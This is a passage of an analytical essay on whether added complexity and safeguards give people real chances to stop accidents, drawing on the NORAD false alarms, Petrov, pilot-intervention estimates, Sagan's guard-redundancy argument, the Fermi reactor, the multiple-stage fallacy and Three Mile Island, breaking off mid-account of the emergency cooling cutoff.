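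The new display gave NORAD's officers an opportunity they had lacked. The new test message made one kind of false alarm less likely, so people had fewer false alarms to catch. SAC's comparison made an unnecessary alert less likely, but it used up some of the few minutes crews would need in a real attack.

The first remedy did not work well. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, explains that after 3 June staff modified a computer program to recognise the same error if it recurred. The error recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the modification did not immediately identify it. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. This is the kind of trouble Cook describes, though one failed repair is weak evidence for Cook's general claim about remedies.

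### The alarms of November 1979 and September 1983

The officers on duty in June 1980 were fortunate that the fault produced nonsense. On 9 November 1979, software simulating a large Soviet attack had entered NORAD's live warning displays. Early press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion and notes that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated.

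The simulated attack appeared at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon at the same time, so officers could not expose it by comparing their screens. It was also an exercise designed to resemble an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* mentions two reasons for doubt: relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, and the radar sites reported no missiles. The satellites had not confirmed an attack after six minutes either, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. By then ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off without him on board.

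Accounts differ on how convincing the alarm was. NORAD's staff later told Senator Hart that they had thought it very probably false almost from the start. But in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, wrote that Odom telephoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. If both accounts are accurate, officers in Colorado had good reason to reject the warning well before Brzezinski did.

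There had been an earlier chance to prevent this alarm. NORAD's officials had recognised the danger of testing software on the live system and had asked for a separate computer. The decision not to fund one resembles the manager's refusal to buy a second level switch for the solvent tank. After the November alarm, the Pentagon approved a separate test facility in under two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18.

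The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter to expect more false alarms but promised that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose work the National Security Archive summarises, was less confident. He thought officials might have reacted more strongly if an alarm had come during a crisis or while the Soviet Union was testing missiles. If the faulty circuit had failed during the Soviet launch exercise of March 1980, the sensors would have been detecting real missiles, and officers could not have dismissed the warning on the grounds that the sensors showed none.

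Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, had less evidence to go on in September 1983. Soviet satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars showed nothing, but they could not have detected a missile until some minutes after its launch. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov later said he had been far from certain. His reasoning was sound, but it would have failed if the false attack had been as large as the one on the American screens in 1979.

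The American warning system gave many people a chance to object because its designers arranged it that way. Adding technology does not necessarily give more people that chance. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders. Under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few people in a bunker could start the launch of the remaining missiles.

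### High reliability organisations

Sagan treats the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as what Perrow calls normal accidents, which are to be expected in a complex, tightly coupled system. A rival group of researchers thinks a well-run organisation can avoid most such accidents. The group includes Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, and the psychologist Karl Weick. They studied what they called high reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious failures. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) lists the main cases as two American aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, the management of an electricity grid, and firefighting teams.

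Aircraft carriers show how an organisation can turn extra people into usable opportunities for override. Even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority to abort a landing. At least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, the equipment that catches an aircraft as it lands, and a more senior officer oversees them. Anyone who notices a problem has to stay with it until they solve it or someone else takes responsibility. Weick adds that these organisations use stories, simulations and imagined failures to learn about accidents too serious to risk having.

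La Porte and Paula Consolini also emphasise agreement about goals. Everyone in the organisation is supposed to value safety as well as performance, so a sailor who stops a landing does not expect punishment for the delay. An opportunity to stop work is less useful to someone who expects to suffer for taking it, which is also why the financial penalties at Buncefield mattered.

Dulac and colleagues reply that the organisations in these studies were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled, so their safety does not count against Perrow. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and limits how the sectors affect one another. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart that they can usually correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its planes or send them elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini themselves describe people who make decisions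 with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which is almost the opposite of interactive complexity.

For contrast, Dulac and colleagues point to the space shuttle. It had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, some of which had backups, and over 3,000 waivers let NASA fly it with unresolved problems. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch, but still did not fully understand why. Even a worker with complete freedom to stop a launch would have struggled to know which of these problems justified doing so.

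Authority to intervene is also easier to share when stopping is safe. A sailor on a carrier can abort a landing but cannot order one, and the conditions for aborting are fairly simple. If the sailor is wrong, the pilot normally flies round and tries again. Other systems have no harmless option like this, and an action that makes sense to one person may be dangerous when combined with someone else's. Dulac and colleagues cite the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, Belgium, where the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable did not know how their decisions affected one another.

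Another objection concerns how Roberts identifies a high reliability organisation. An organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that an analyst can imagine a disaster at almost any second of hazardous work, so nearly every organisation that is still operating would qualify. They would rather compare accident rates for the same activity over the same operating time. By this measure, carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

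The reply successfully defends Perrow, at least for carriers and air traffic control, but it does not settle whether complexity adds opportunities, because that depends on the kind of complexity. Dividing the sky into sectors adds controllers, handovers and rules, which make the system larger but also give people more time to correct mistakes. Air traffic control is therefore good evidence that adding parts and people can create usable opportunities, but not that interactive complexity can.

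Critics also risk circular reasoning. If they call a system loosely coupled whenever its staff recover from mistakes, no safe organisation could ever count against Perrow's theory. Dulac and colleagues avoid this with air traffic control by pointing to things anyone can check, such as the distance between aircraft. They make no comparable argument about the electricity grid, which is a harder case for them because a fault can spread within seconds.

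### Pilots who prevent accidents

Airlines provide much more data than missile warning or aircraft carriers do. Safety researchers often report that human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents. In 2016 Uber, which was planning an air taxi network, cited the prominence of pilot error to argue for full autonomy "as quickly as possible".

In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) object that accident statistics leave out the flights that people kept safe. They compare this to a problem the statistician Abraham Wald solved during the Second World War. Military planners had recorded where returning aircraft had bullet holes and wanted to put armour there. Wald advised them to armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back.

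Jon Holbrook, the lead researcher, later estimated how often pilots intervene. Barshi (2025), in *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, a presentation by another NASA researcher, sets out the calculation:

1. Between 2007 and 2016, jets made about 244 million departures worldwide and had 388 accidents.
2. If human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310.
3. Pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. Applied to the 243,999,612 flights without an accident, this gives 48,799,922 flights with an intervention.
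4. Dividing 48,799,922 by 310 gives about 157,000 interventions for every accident attributed to human error.

NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) presents the result as a "thought exercise". The article appeared in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union that campaigns against reducing the number of pilots in the cockpit.

The 20% comes from a working group of the aviation industry and the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The group had data from 9,155 flights around the world on which trained observers watched the crew. This is a better source than pilots' own reports, because pilots choose which events to report. But the calculation applies the 20% to every jet flight in the world for ten years, and combines it with an error rate from both civil and military accidents.

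A bigger difficulty is that many of these malfunctions would not have caused an accident. A pilot who switches to a backup radio has managed a malfunction, but the flight might have been safe without the switch. Holbrook and colleagues note that crews recover seamlessly in most cases. To find out how many accidents pilots prevented, an analyst would need to know how many malfunctions would have ended in an accident if the pilots had done nothing. The calculation doesn't estimate that number, and the result depends heavily on what number is assumed.

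| Malfunctions that would cause an accident without the pilots | Accidents prevented in ten years | Prevented for each accident attributed to human error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | 0.16 |

Holbrook's broader point still holds fairly well. Pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to if more than about one malfunction in 157,000 is dangerous enough to need them, and that threshold seems very low. The table also omits storms, runway conflicts and other hazards that pilots deal with on flights where nothing breaks. But the original figure counts every malfunction that a pilot handles, while it counts an error only when an accident follows. A fair ratio would compare accidents prevented with accidents pilots contributed to, and a ratio of 16 or 157 is far less striking than 157,000.

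Barshi also argues that pilots intervene in some way on every flight, and that human limitations lie behind every accident. On those assumptions he gets a larger figure, with human capabilities keeping 628,865 flights safe for each accident. This is the number of flights without an accident divided by the number with one. An aircraft that flew itself with the same safety record would produce the same ratio, so the figure does not measure what the pilots did.

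Pilots depart from published plans very often. Holbrook and colleagues describe an analysis of more than ten million flights into 32 American airports, which compared each aircraft's path with the official arrival procedure. Only 12.4% followed the prescribed route and heights throughout, even with an allowance of a mile to either side and 300 feet up or down. Some crews may have been avoiding storms, but the tracks alone don't show why crews departed from the procedure, so nobody can tell how many of these departures made a flight safer.

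None of these figures compares simpler aircraft with more complex ones, so they cannot show that complexity adds opportunities. A more complex aircraft might have more interventions just because more things go wrong. For example, a simple aircraft might have a malfunction on 10% of its flights, with pilots failing to cope with one malfunction in a million. A more complex aircraft might have a malfunction on 20% of its flights, with pilots failing to cope with two in a million. The complex aircraft would then give its pilots twice as many occasions to intervene, but have four times as many accidents.

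Holbrook and colleagues argue that as systems become more complex, they can enter more states that their designers did not anticipate, and operators have to make up for the gaps in the design. This adds to the operators' workload and makes the outcome less predictable. On this account, complexity creates more occasions for a person to step in, but many of them arise because the complexity has caused a problem.

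The argument draws on the psychologist Erik Hollnagel's "Safety-II", which studies why work usually goes right. Hollnagel contrasts it with "Safety-I", which concentrates on failures. Leveson rejects the contrast, arguing that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Her objection does not affect Holbrook's arithmetic, but it weakens any suggestion that engineers have ignored how people keep systems safe.

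A useful comparison would follow two generations of aircraft on similar routes and record how often something went wrong, whether the pilots noticed in time, and whether they had the means to correct it. Barshi suspects that pilots are losing those means. He warns that designers trying to protect an aircraft from its pilots' mistakes can also remove the pilots' ability to intervene, and that a pilot whose only job is to step in during a rare emergency is likely to fail.

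## Do added safeguards give independent chances?

Defence in depth uses successive safeguards, each meant to stop what the earlier ones missed. It works best when the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. A simple probability model shows how much protection they give in that case, and how much of it is lost when they share a weakness. The model's figures are illustrative, not measured at real plants.

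### The basic calculation

Suppose a fault starts a sequence that will end in an accident unless someone stops it. There are *n* intervention points along the way, and the person at point *i* stops the sequence with probability *p*ᵢ. If the points are independent, a failure at one does not change the chance of failure at another. The probability that the sequence gets through is then:

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

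Three points that each work half the time let through 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5% of faults. Ten points that each work 15% of the time let through 19.7%, so the second system is worse despite having more than three times as many points. It would match the first if each point worked about 19% of the time. A purely nominal opportunity has a *p* of zero, so adding one doesn't change the share of faults that get through.

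Complexity may also create more faults for people to catch. Suppose a simple plant has 10 faults a year and three intervention points that each stop 50% of the faults that reach them. 12.5% of its faults get through, causing 1.25 accidents a year. A more complex plant has 30 faults a year and six points that each stop 40%. Only 4.7% of its faults get through, but they cause 1.4 accidents a year. Its staff also stop 28.6 faults a year, compared with 8.75 in the simple plant, so a manager who counted only successful interventions would wrongly conclude that the complex plant was safer.

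The comparison is close. The complex plant would have about 1.14 accidents a year, and be the safer plant, if each point in it worked 42% of the time instead of 40%. The model cannot show whether complexity helps, because that depends on how many faults and points it adds and how well each point works.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers multiply probabilities because they often have no other way to demonstrate very high reliability. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that American regulators expect a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, which is far longer than any laboratory test. But if one component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, two independent ones have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, and engineers can calculate that figure without further testing.

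Safeguards are not independent if one cause can disable several of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had descended out of the cloud. The industry had wrongly considered a quadruple engine failure so unlikely that it trained pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. This weakened the human safeguard too, because pilots learned to disbelieve a true signal.

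To include a shared cause in the model, let *c* be the probability that it disables every point. The chance that a fault gets through becomes:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × the product above

Ten independent points that each catch 50% of faults would let through about 0.1% of them. If *c* is 5%, ten points would let through about 5.1%. Adding an eleventh point barely changes that figure, while halving *c* reduces it to 2.6%. A designer who already has many safeguards may gain more by looking for what they share than by adding another.

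The solvent tank's two alarms show how the error arises. Suppose the gauge is stuck on one in 20 of the occasions when the tank is about to overfill, which silences both alarms. The rest of the time, each alarm prompts the right response nine times in ten, the most that HSE allows for an ordinary alarm. Each alarm then fails 14.5% of the time. Both fail on 6% of occasions, not the 2.1% found by multiplying 14.5% by itself. Once the first alarm has failed, the second fails 41% of the time, because the gauge is then much more likely to be stuck. Even 6% is too low, since the same operator has to answer both alarms.

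Engineers try to avoid shared weaknesses by building backups differently from the original, much as the American missile warning system used satellites and radars that detected different physical effects. This helps, but according to Downer, experiments show that it helps less than full independence would. Designers with similar training tend to find similar solutions, and their products have to work in the same surroundings, so two engines of different design may both fail if they take in a large swan.

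Safeguards that have no physical connection can still fail together if people make the same mistake on each. A Lockheed L-1011 airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft on long ocean routes must not let the same person do the same maintenance job on both engines.

### Sagan's argument about extra guards

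After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. The paper is about redundancy, the use of backups that can do a job if the first person or component fails. Each guard might notice an attack and stop it, so the argument applies to many other jobs in which several people watch for the same danger.

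Common-cause failure is the first of Sagan's three reasons. Every new guard is another person who might be working for the attackers, and one insider may be able to defeat all the other guards. Extra machinery has the same drawback if one part can destroy the rest. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With a single engine, the chance of disaster is 10%. A second engine cuts it to 2.8%, but with four engines it rises to 3.9%, because the extra protection against losing all power is smaller than the extra risk of an explosion. Boeing has used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines.

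The second reason is shirking, in which each person makes less effort because others are watching too. In the model, this lowers every *p* as the number of points rises. The design researcher Don Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of it, and Norman concludes that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of finding the mistake. The crash alone cannot show this, because nobody knows what a smaller group would have found.

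Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. A driver with a seat belt may go faster, and a plant manager with a second limit switch may let a process run past the first. The safeguards then have more faults to catch. Dulac and colleagues see a similar effect in the *Challenger* launch. The booster joint had a second O-ring behind the first, which helped persuade managers that the shuttle would survive a cold launch even if the first ring failed.

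Norman adds a fourth problem, which is that the most dedicated workers will defeat a safeguard that gets in the way of the job, for example by propping a locked door open with a waste basket.

### Bunn's reply

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, agrees that guards affect one another's performance but questions how much. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) examines a numerical example of Sagan's in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, each guard's effectiveness is zero.

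Bunn shows that this collapse depends on subtracting the 15 points. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force becomes stronger than it ever was in Sagan's example, and then declines slowly. Putting Bunn's alternatives into the formula for independent points gives these results:

| Assumption about each guard's effectiveness | 1 guard | 3 guards | 6 guards | 9 guards |
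|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 75%, minus 15 points for each extra guard | 75% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts at 75%, multiplied by 0.85 for each extra guard | 75% | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| Starts at 75%, multiplied by 0.95 for each extra guard | 75% | 97% | 99% | Over 99% |
| Starts at 10%, multiplied by 1.2 for each extra guard | 10% | 37% | 82% | 99% |

The last row covers the possibility that guards make one another more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, so a larger force might be more willing to fight. A larger staff can also require two people for any critical task, which limits what one insider can do. An insider who would be disastrous in a force of five may also matter little in a force of 20.

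Bunn considers the multiplying model more plausible than the subtracting one, partly because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, so their managers evidently do not believe they should stop at a handful of guards. This evidence is fairly weak because, as Sagan points out, leaders also add guards to be seen doing something.

Neither side had data on how a guard force's effectiveness changes with its size. Bunn suggests collecting such data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a site, but admits that the exercises may hide shirking because the guards know they are being tested. Bunn also notes that a site that expands its force in a hurry may shorten training, weaken background checks or make tired guards work longer hours, all of which would strengthen Sagan's case.

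### Ghaffarzadegan's simulation

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) used a computer simulation to test Sagan's three reasons. According to an earlier conference version, the simulated site needs ten guards and starts with eight. Managers hire more whenever security seems too low, but they take months to notice a change.

In the run with common-cause failure, managers can properly supervise only ten guards. As the force grows beyond that, infiltrators get in more easily and strengthen the attackers. Security improves at first but falls before it reaches the target, so the managers hire still more guards, which makes the problem worse. This supports Sagan's claim that the policy can backfire.

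The results on shirking partly support Sagan. By itself, shirking wasted guards without making the site less secure in the long run, but it made the common-cause problem worse. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that each guard's effectiveness falls to 70% when the site has 20% more guards than it needs, and never drops below 55%. If a site needs ten guards, then 12 do the work of 8.4, and it takes about 17 to do the work of ten. A manager who stopped hiring at 12 would therefore have a less secure site than one who stopped at ten, and the simulated managers avoid this only because they keep hiring.

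The simulation did not directly support the hypothesis that overcompensation backfires by itself. Managers who felt secure opened more risky facilities and then hired guards to protect them. The managers also used the facilities less when they noticed serious trouble, which slightly reduced the common-cause problem. Over a longer period, though, the expansion left the site vulnerable to infiltration, no matter how weak the attackers were at the start.

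Ghaffarzadegan's remedy was to increase supervision along with the number of guards, which brought security up to the target in the simulation. The model's relationships were assumed, so the results show what would happen if Sagan's mechanisms worked that way. They are not evidence that real guards shirk or that real sites lose control of them.

### The Fermi reactor

In October 1966, a safeguard at the Enrico Fermi reactor in Michigan, which was cooled by liquid sodium, caused the kind of harm it was meant to limit. The nuclear engineer Dave Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that late in the design, someone worried that if the core melted, molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The designers therefore added sloping metal guides to spread the fuel out, and covered them with six thin liners of zirconium, which has a high melting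 point.

Two of the liners broke loose, and the sodium carried them up towards the core. Tests and calculations after the accident indicated that a liner had blocked about 97% of the coolant flow through two fuel assemblies, according to Lochbaum's *Meltdown Proof* (2013). Nearly 40% of one assembly and about 25% of the other melted. Costello (1969) reports in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* that engineers found the second loose liner only after draining the sodium from the vessel, two years after the accident. It was flatter than the first and so more likely to have caused the blockage.

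The plant's staff had several chances to intervene. Sodium was leaving some fuel assemblies 20 to 25% hotter than expected in June 1966, and 40 to 47% hotter in August. Staff suspected faulty thermometers, so they shut the reactor down and moved four assemblies to see whether the high readings moved with them. They restarted it on 4 October. The next afternoon, at about 15% of full power, some temperatures were still too high, and the operators had withdrawn the control rods further than that power level should have required. At 3:09 p.m. radiation alarms sounded in several parts of the plant, and the operators shut the reactor down.

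The staff had the temperature readings, the authority to stop and four months to do so, but they did not understand what the readings meant. Lochbaum argues that they should have investigated properly in the summer, and that a reviewer could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a liner came loose. That question seems more obvious in hindsight than it was. The temperature readings are stronger evidence of a missed opportunity, because the staff had them at the time and a similar reactor in California had partly melted seven years earlier after similar warnings.

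Workers later removed the guides, after deciding that the guides served no useful safety purpose, and added new safeguards. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969), the government's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards approved of guards that the owners had fitted at the fuel assemblies' inlets to prevent another blockage, and noted a new monitor for detecting damaged fuel. The reactor then went back into operation.

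### Other ways to make a system safer

Perrow uses the Fermi accident as evidence that safety devices can cause accidents. He argues that trying to make complex, tightly coupled systems safer adds complexity and so makes accidents more likely. Dulac, Marais and Leveson accept much of this as a criticism of redundancy. They point out that even a simple barrier adds a new way for things to go wrong, because it may fail. But they think Perrow is too pessimistic, because redundancy is only one way to improve safety, and among the least effective and most expensive.

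Dulac and colleagues would rather remove a hazard than guard against it. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that affect one another, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires. Several of these changes make a system simpler. The solvent depot could have its pipeline send a fixed batch of 5,000 cubic metres and then stop automatically. The liquid would end up about half a metre below the tank's rim, whatever the gauge showed.

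That change would give the operator no new opportunities for override and make the existing ones less important. A safer system may have fewer intervention points because fewer sequences need stopping. In the model, removing a hazard reduces the number of starting faults, so it helps even if the safeguards share a weakness.

Designers cannot always remove the hazard. A petrol depot has to store petrol, and a missile warning system cannot eliminate the missiles. Dulac and colleagues also acknowledge that companies choose complex, tightly coupled designs because these often do more or cost less. They think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but how much performance to give up for safety is partly a moral and political decision.

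### The multiple-stage fallacy

A long list of safeguards can make a disaster look much less likely than it is. If an analyst lists 12 intervention points and gives each a 50% chance of working, only one fault in 4,096 gets through. If each really works only 10% of the time, more than a quarter of faults get through. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number.

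Yudkowsky's main example is a political forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

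Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such forecasts. The most important is forgetting to estimate each step's probability as if all the earlier steps had already happened. Suppose that 90% of chemical plants are well run, with safeguards that each work 90% of the time, and 10% are badly run, with safeguards that each work 20% of the time. The average safeguard works 83% of the time, so an analyst who assumes independence expects three in a row to fail 0.5% of the time. The true figure is 5.2%, because nearly all the triple failures happen at badly run plants. After three failures, a fourth safeguard has only a 21% chance of working. Bhopal, where several safeguards were out of action at once, resembled the badly run plants.

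One safeguard's failure can also make the next one more likely to work than it is on average. For example, an operator who has just seen an alarm fail may check the next reading more carefully.

The second error is to overlook other routes to the same outcome. Three good safeguards against overfilling a tank don't protect against a leak in its floor. The third is that people hesitate to give extreme probabilities, so every extra step lowers the estimate further, and someone who wants an event to look unlikely can keep adding steps.

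Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, that is, that someone frozen after death will one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he had found only one realistic route to success. He concedes that it is hard to imagine a surprising success fully enough to adjust the probabilities of the later steps, and that his first version included so many "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. But he defends the method because businesses routinely use it to predict how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and it works better for them than guessing the total.

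The dispute matters for estimates of catastrophe from AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the argument for such a catastrophe into six premises and estimates a probability of about 5% by 2070. Nate Soares considers that figure much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and some critics call the estimate an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. To show that it is wrong, critics would have to identify a premise that deserves a higher probability or a route to catastrophe that the six leave out, because using six premises is not an error by itself.

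Analysts can also make the opposite mistake. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that listing separate routes to an outcome can make the outcome look too likely. If an analyst lists 20 mutually exclusive ways for a plant to explode and rates each at 3% when each one's true probability is 1%, the total comes to 60% instead of 20%.

Multiplying the probabilities for each step is correct as long as each one takes account of what has already happened. Those probabilities are hard to estimate, especially for the last safeguards, because good early safeguards leave few cases for the later ones. The American missile warning record, for example, contains a fair amount of evidence about how duty officers handle a false warning, very little about senior officers, and none about a president.

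## Why might complexity remove opportunities?

The probability model treats the chance of success at each intervention point as given. Perrow argues that some systems lower that chance by their nature, because the people at each point can't work out what is happening until it is too late. He developed this argument after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He prepared a paper on the accident's organisational aspects for the official inquiry and published his own analysis, *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (1981).

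### Normal accident theory

The theory assumes that any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators. Designers add backups and alarms for the failures they foresee. But according to *Accidents, Normal*, two or more small failures will occasionally interact in a way nobody anticipated. The interaction defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls this a system accident, or normal accident. By "normal" he means that such accidents are an inescapable result of how the system works, even if they are very rare.

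Perrow attributes interactive complexity to parts that are close together or share a connection, controls that affect one another, and operators' dependence on indirect information. Closeness alone can make parts interact in unexpected ways. Perrow reports that at the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia in 1980, a janitor's shirt caught on the handle of a circuit breaker and cut the power to the control rod mechanism. The reactor shut itself down, so the only harm was a bill of several hundred thousand dollars, but few analysts would have included this sequence in an event tree.

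In a tightly coupled system, the process can't be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Operators can substitute other equipment or supplies only if the designers provided for it.

Interactive complexity mainly removes the signal and the understanding that operators need to intervene. Tight coupling removes the time they need, and sometimes the means, since there may be no spare equipment or alternative method.

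Parts can interact unexpectedly even when none of them has failed. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. As expected, its legs produced a false signal when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signal as proof of landing and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had not accounted for how they would affect each other. Nobody on Earth could have stepped in, because radio signals take minutes to travel between Mars and Earth.

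### Who should have the authority?

Perrow also argues that organisations running tightly coupled, interactively complex systems need both central control and local discretion, which he thinks are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to combine. Tight coupling requires central control because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. Operators need discretion to handle interactive complexity because only those close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults.

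Suppose the solvent depot shares its pipeline with two others. A depot operator who is allowed to close the inlet valve without asking can stop an overflow quickly, but the sudden closure may send a pressure surge down the line. Letting only the pipeline's central controller stop the flow makes a surge less likely, but the controller cannot see that the depot's gauge has been unreliable all autumn.

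*Accidents, Normal* finds that risky systems usually have too much central control, and offers no clear solution short of an expensive redesign. One of its examples is Canada's nuclear reactors, which are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The American designs were scaled up from smaller and safer naval reactors.

High reliability researchers argue that good organisations let front-line workers make decisions in a crisis. Leveson and colleagues object that those workers may not know enough about the rest of the system. For example, a pilot who sees danger on the runway should normally abandon the landing and fly round again. But at busy airports, pilots who did this have come too close to aircraft taking off from a runway at right angles to theirs. Neither the pilot nor the controller had the information to see the second danger.

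Leveson and colleagues propose that engineers work out safe emergency responses in advance, considering the whole system, and that everyone be trained to use them. This is sensible for emergencies that engineers can foresee, but Perrow's system accidents are ones they did not anticipate. Operators may then have to break the rules. Doing so has prevented some accidents and caused others, and the information needed to distinguish these cases is usually available only afterwards.

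### Three Mile Island

A reactor like Three Mile Island's heats water under high pressure. This water heats a second circuit, where pumped feedwater boils into steam that drives a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, partly filled with steam, controls the pressure in the reactor's circuit. Operators also used the tank's water level to judge how much water the circuit held.

Just after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps of the plant's second reactor stopped. The turbine shut down two seconds later. Pressure rose in the reactor's circuit, so a relief valve opened, and eight seconds into the accident the reactor shut down too. All this was automatic and worked as intended. But radioactive material in the core still produced about 6% of the pre-shutdown heat, so the core needed cooling.

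| Time | What happened | Chance to intervene | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 March | Water had leaked into the controls of some feedwater valves at least twice. | Repair the fault that probably started the accident | None is obvious |
| 13 seconds in | The relief valve should have closed but stuck open, and water escaped through it. | Close the backup valve | Signal: a light misled the operators |
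| 14 seconds in | Emergency feedwater pumps were running, but two closed valves blocked the water. | Open the two valves | Signal, in part: a maintenance tag covered one of two warning lights |
| About 4½ minutes in | An operator cut the emergency injection of water into the reactor's circuit. | Leave the injection running | Understanding |
| 8 minutes in | An operator found the closed feedwater valves. | Open the two valves | None: the operator opened them |
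| 4:11–4:39 | Escaped water set off an alarm in the reactor building's sump. Staff stopped the sump pumps but did not find the source. | Recognise the leak and stop it | Understanding |
| 4:20 | Instruments counted more neutrons than normal because steam was displacing water in the core. | Recognise that the core was losing water | Understanding |
| 5:14–5:41 | The main coolant pumps shook because they were pumping steam as well as water. Operators shut all four down. | Recognise the boiling and add water | Understanding |
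| 6:22 | Operators closed the backup valve. | Stop the leak | None, but the core was already partly uncovered |
| 6:22–7:20 | The core stayed short of water. | Restart the emergency injection | Unclear: investigators found no explanation for the delay |

At Three Mile Island, the light that misled the operators showed only that the power used to open the relief valve was off. They assumed that the valve had closed. *Accidents, Normal* describes the indications at the plant as correct but misleading, as this one was. A sensor on the valve itself would have shown whether it was closed.

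The temperature of the pipe that drained the valve was also evidence that the valve was open. It reached 285°F (141°C), and an emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as the sign of an open valve. But that valve or another had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was normally hot. The shift supervisor remembered earlier readings of about 200°F and attributed the high temperature to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The plant had tolerated a minor fault that made a useful signal ambiguous, much as the depot's operator had got used to a sticking gauge.

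### Why the operators cut the emergency cooling

Two minutes into the accident, two large pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor's circuit. If the operators had left them on, the accident would have been little more than an inconvenience. But about two and a half minutes later, the operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

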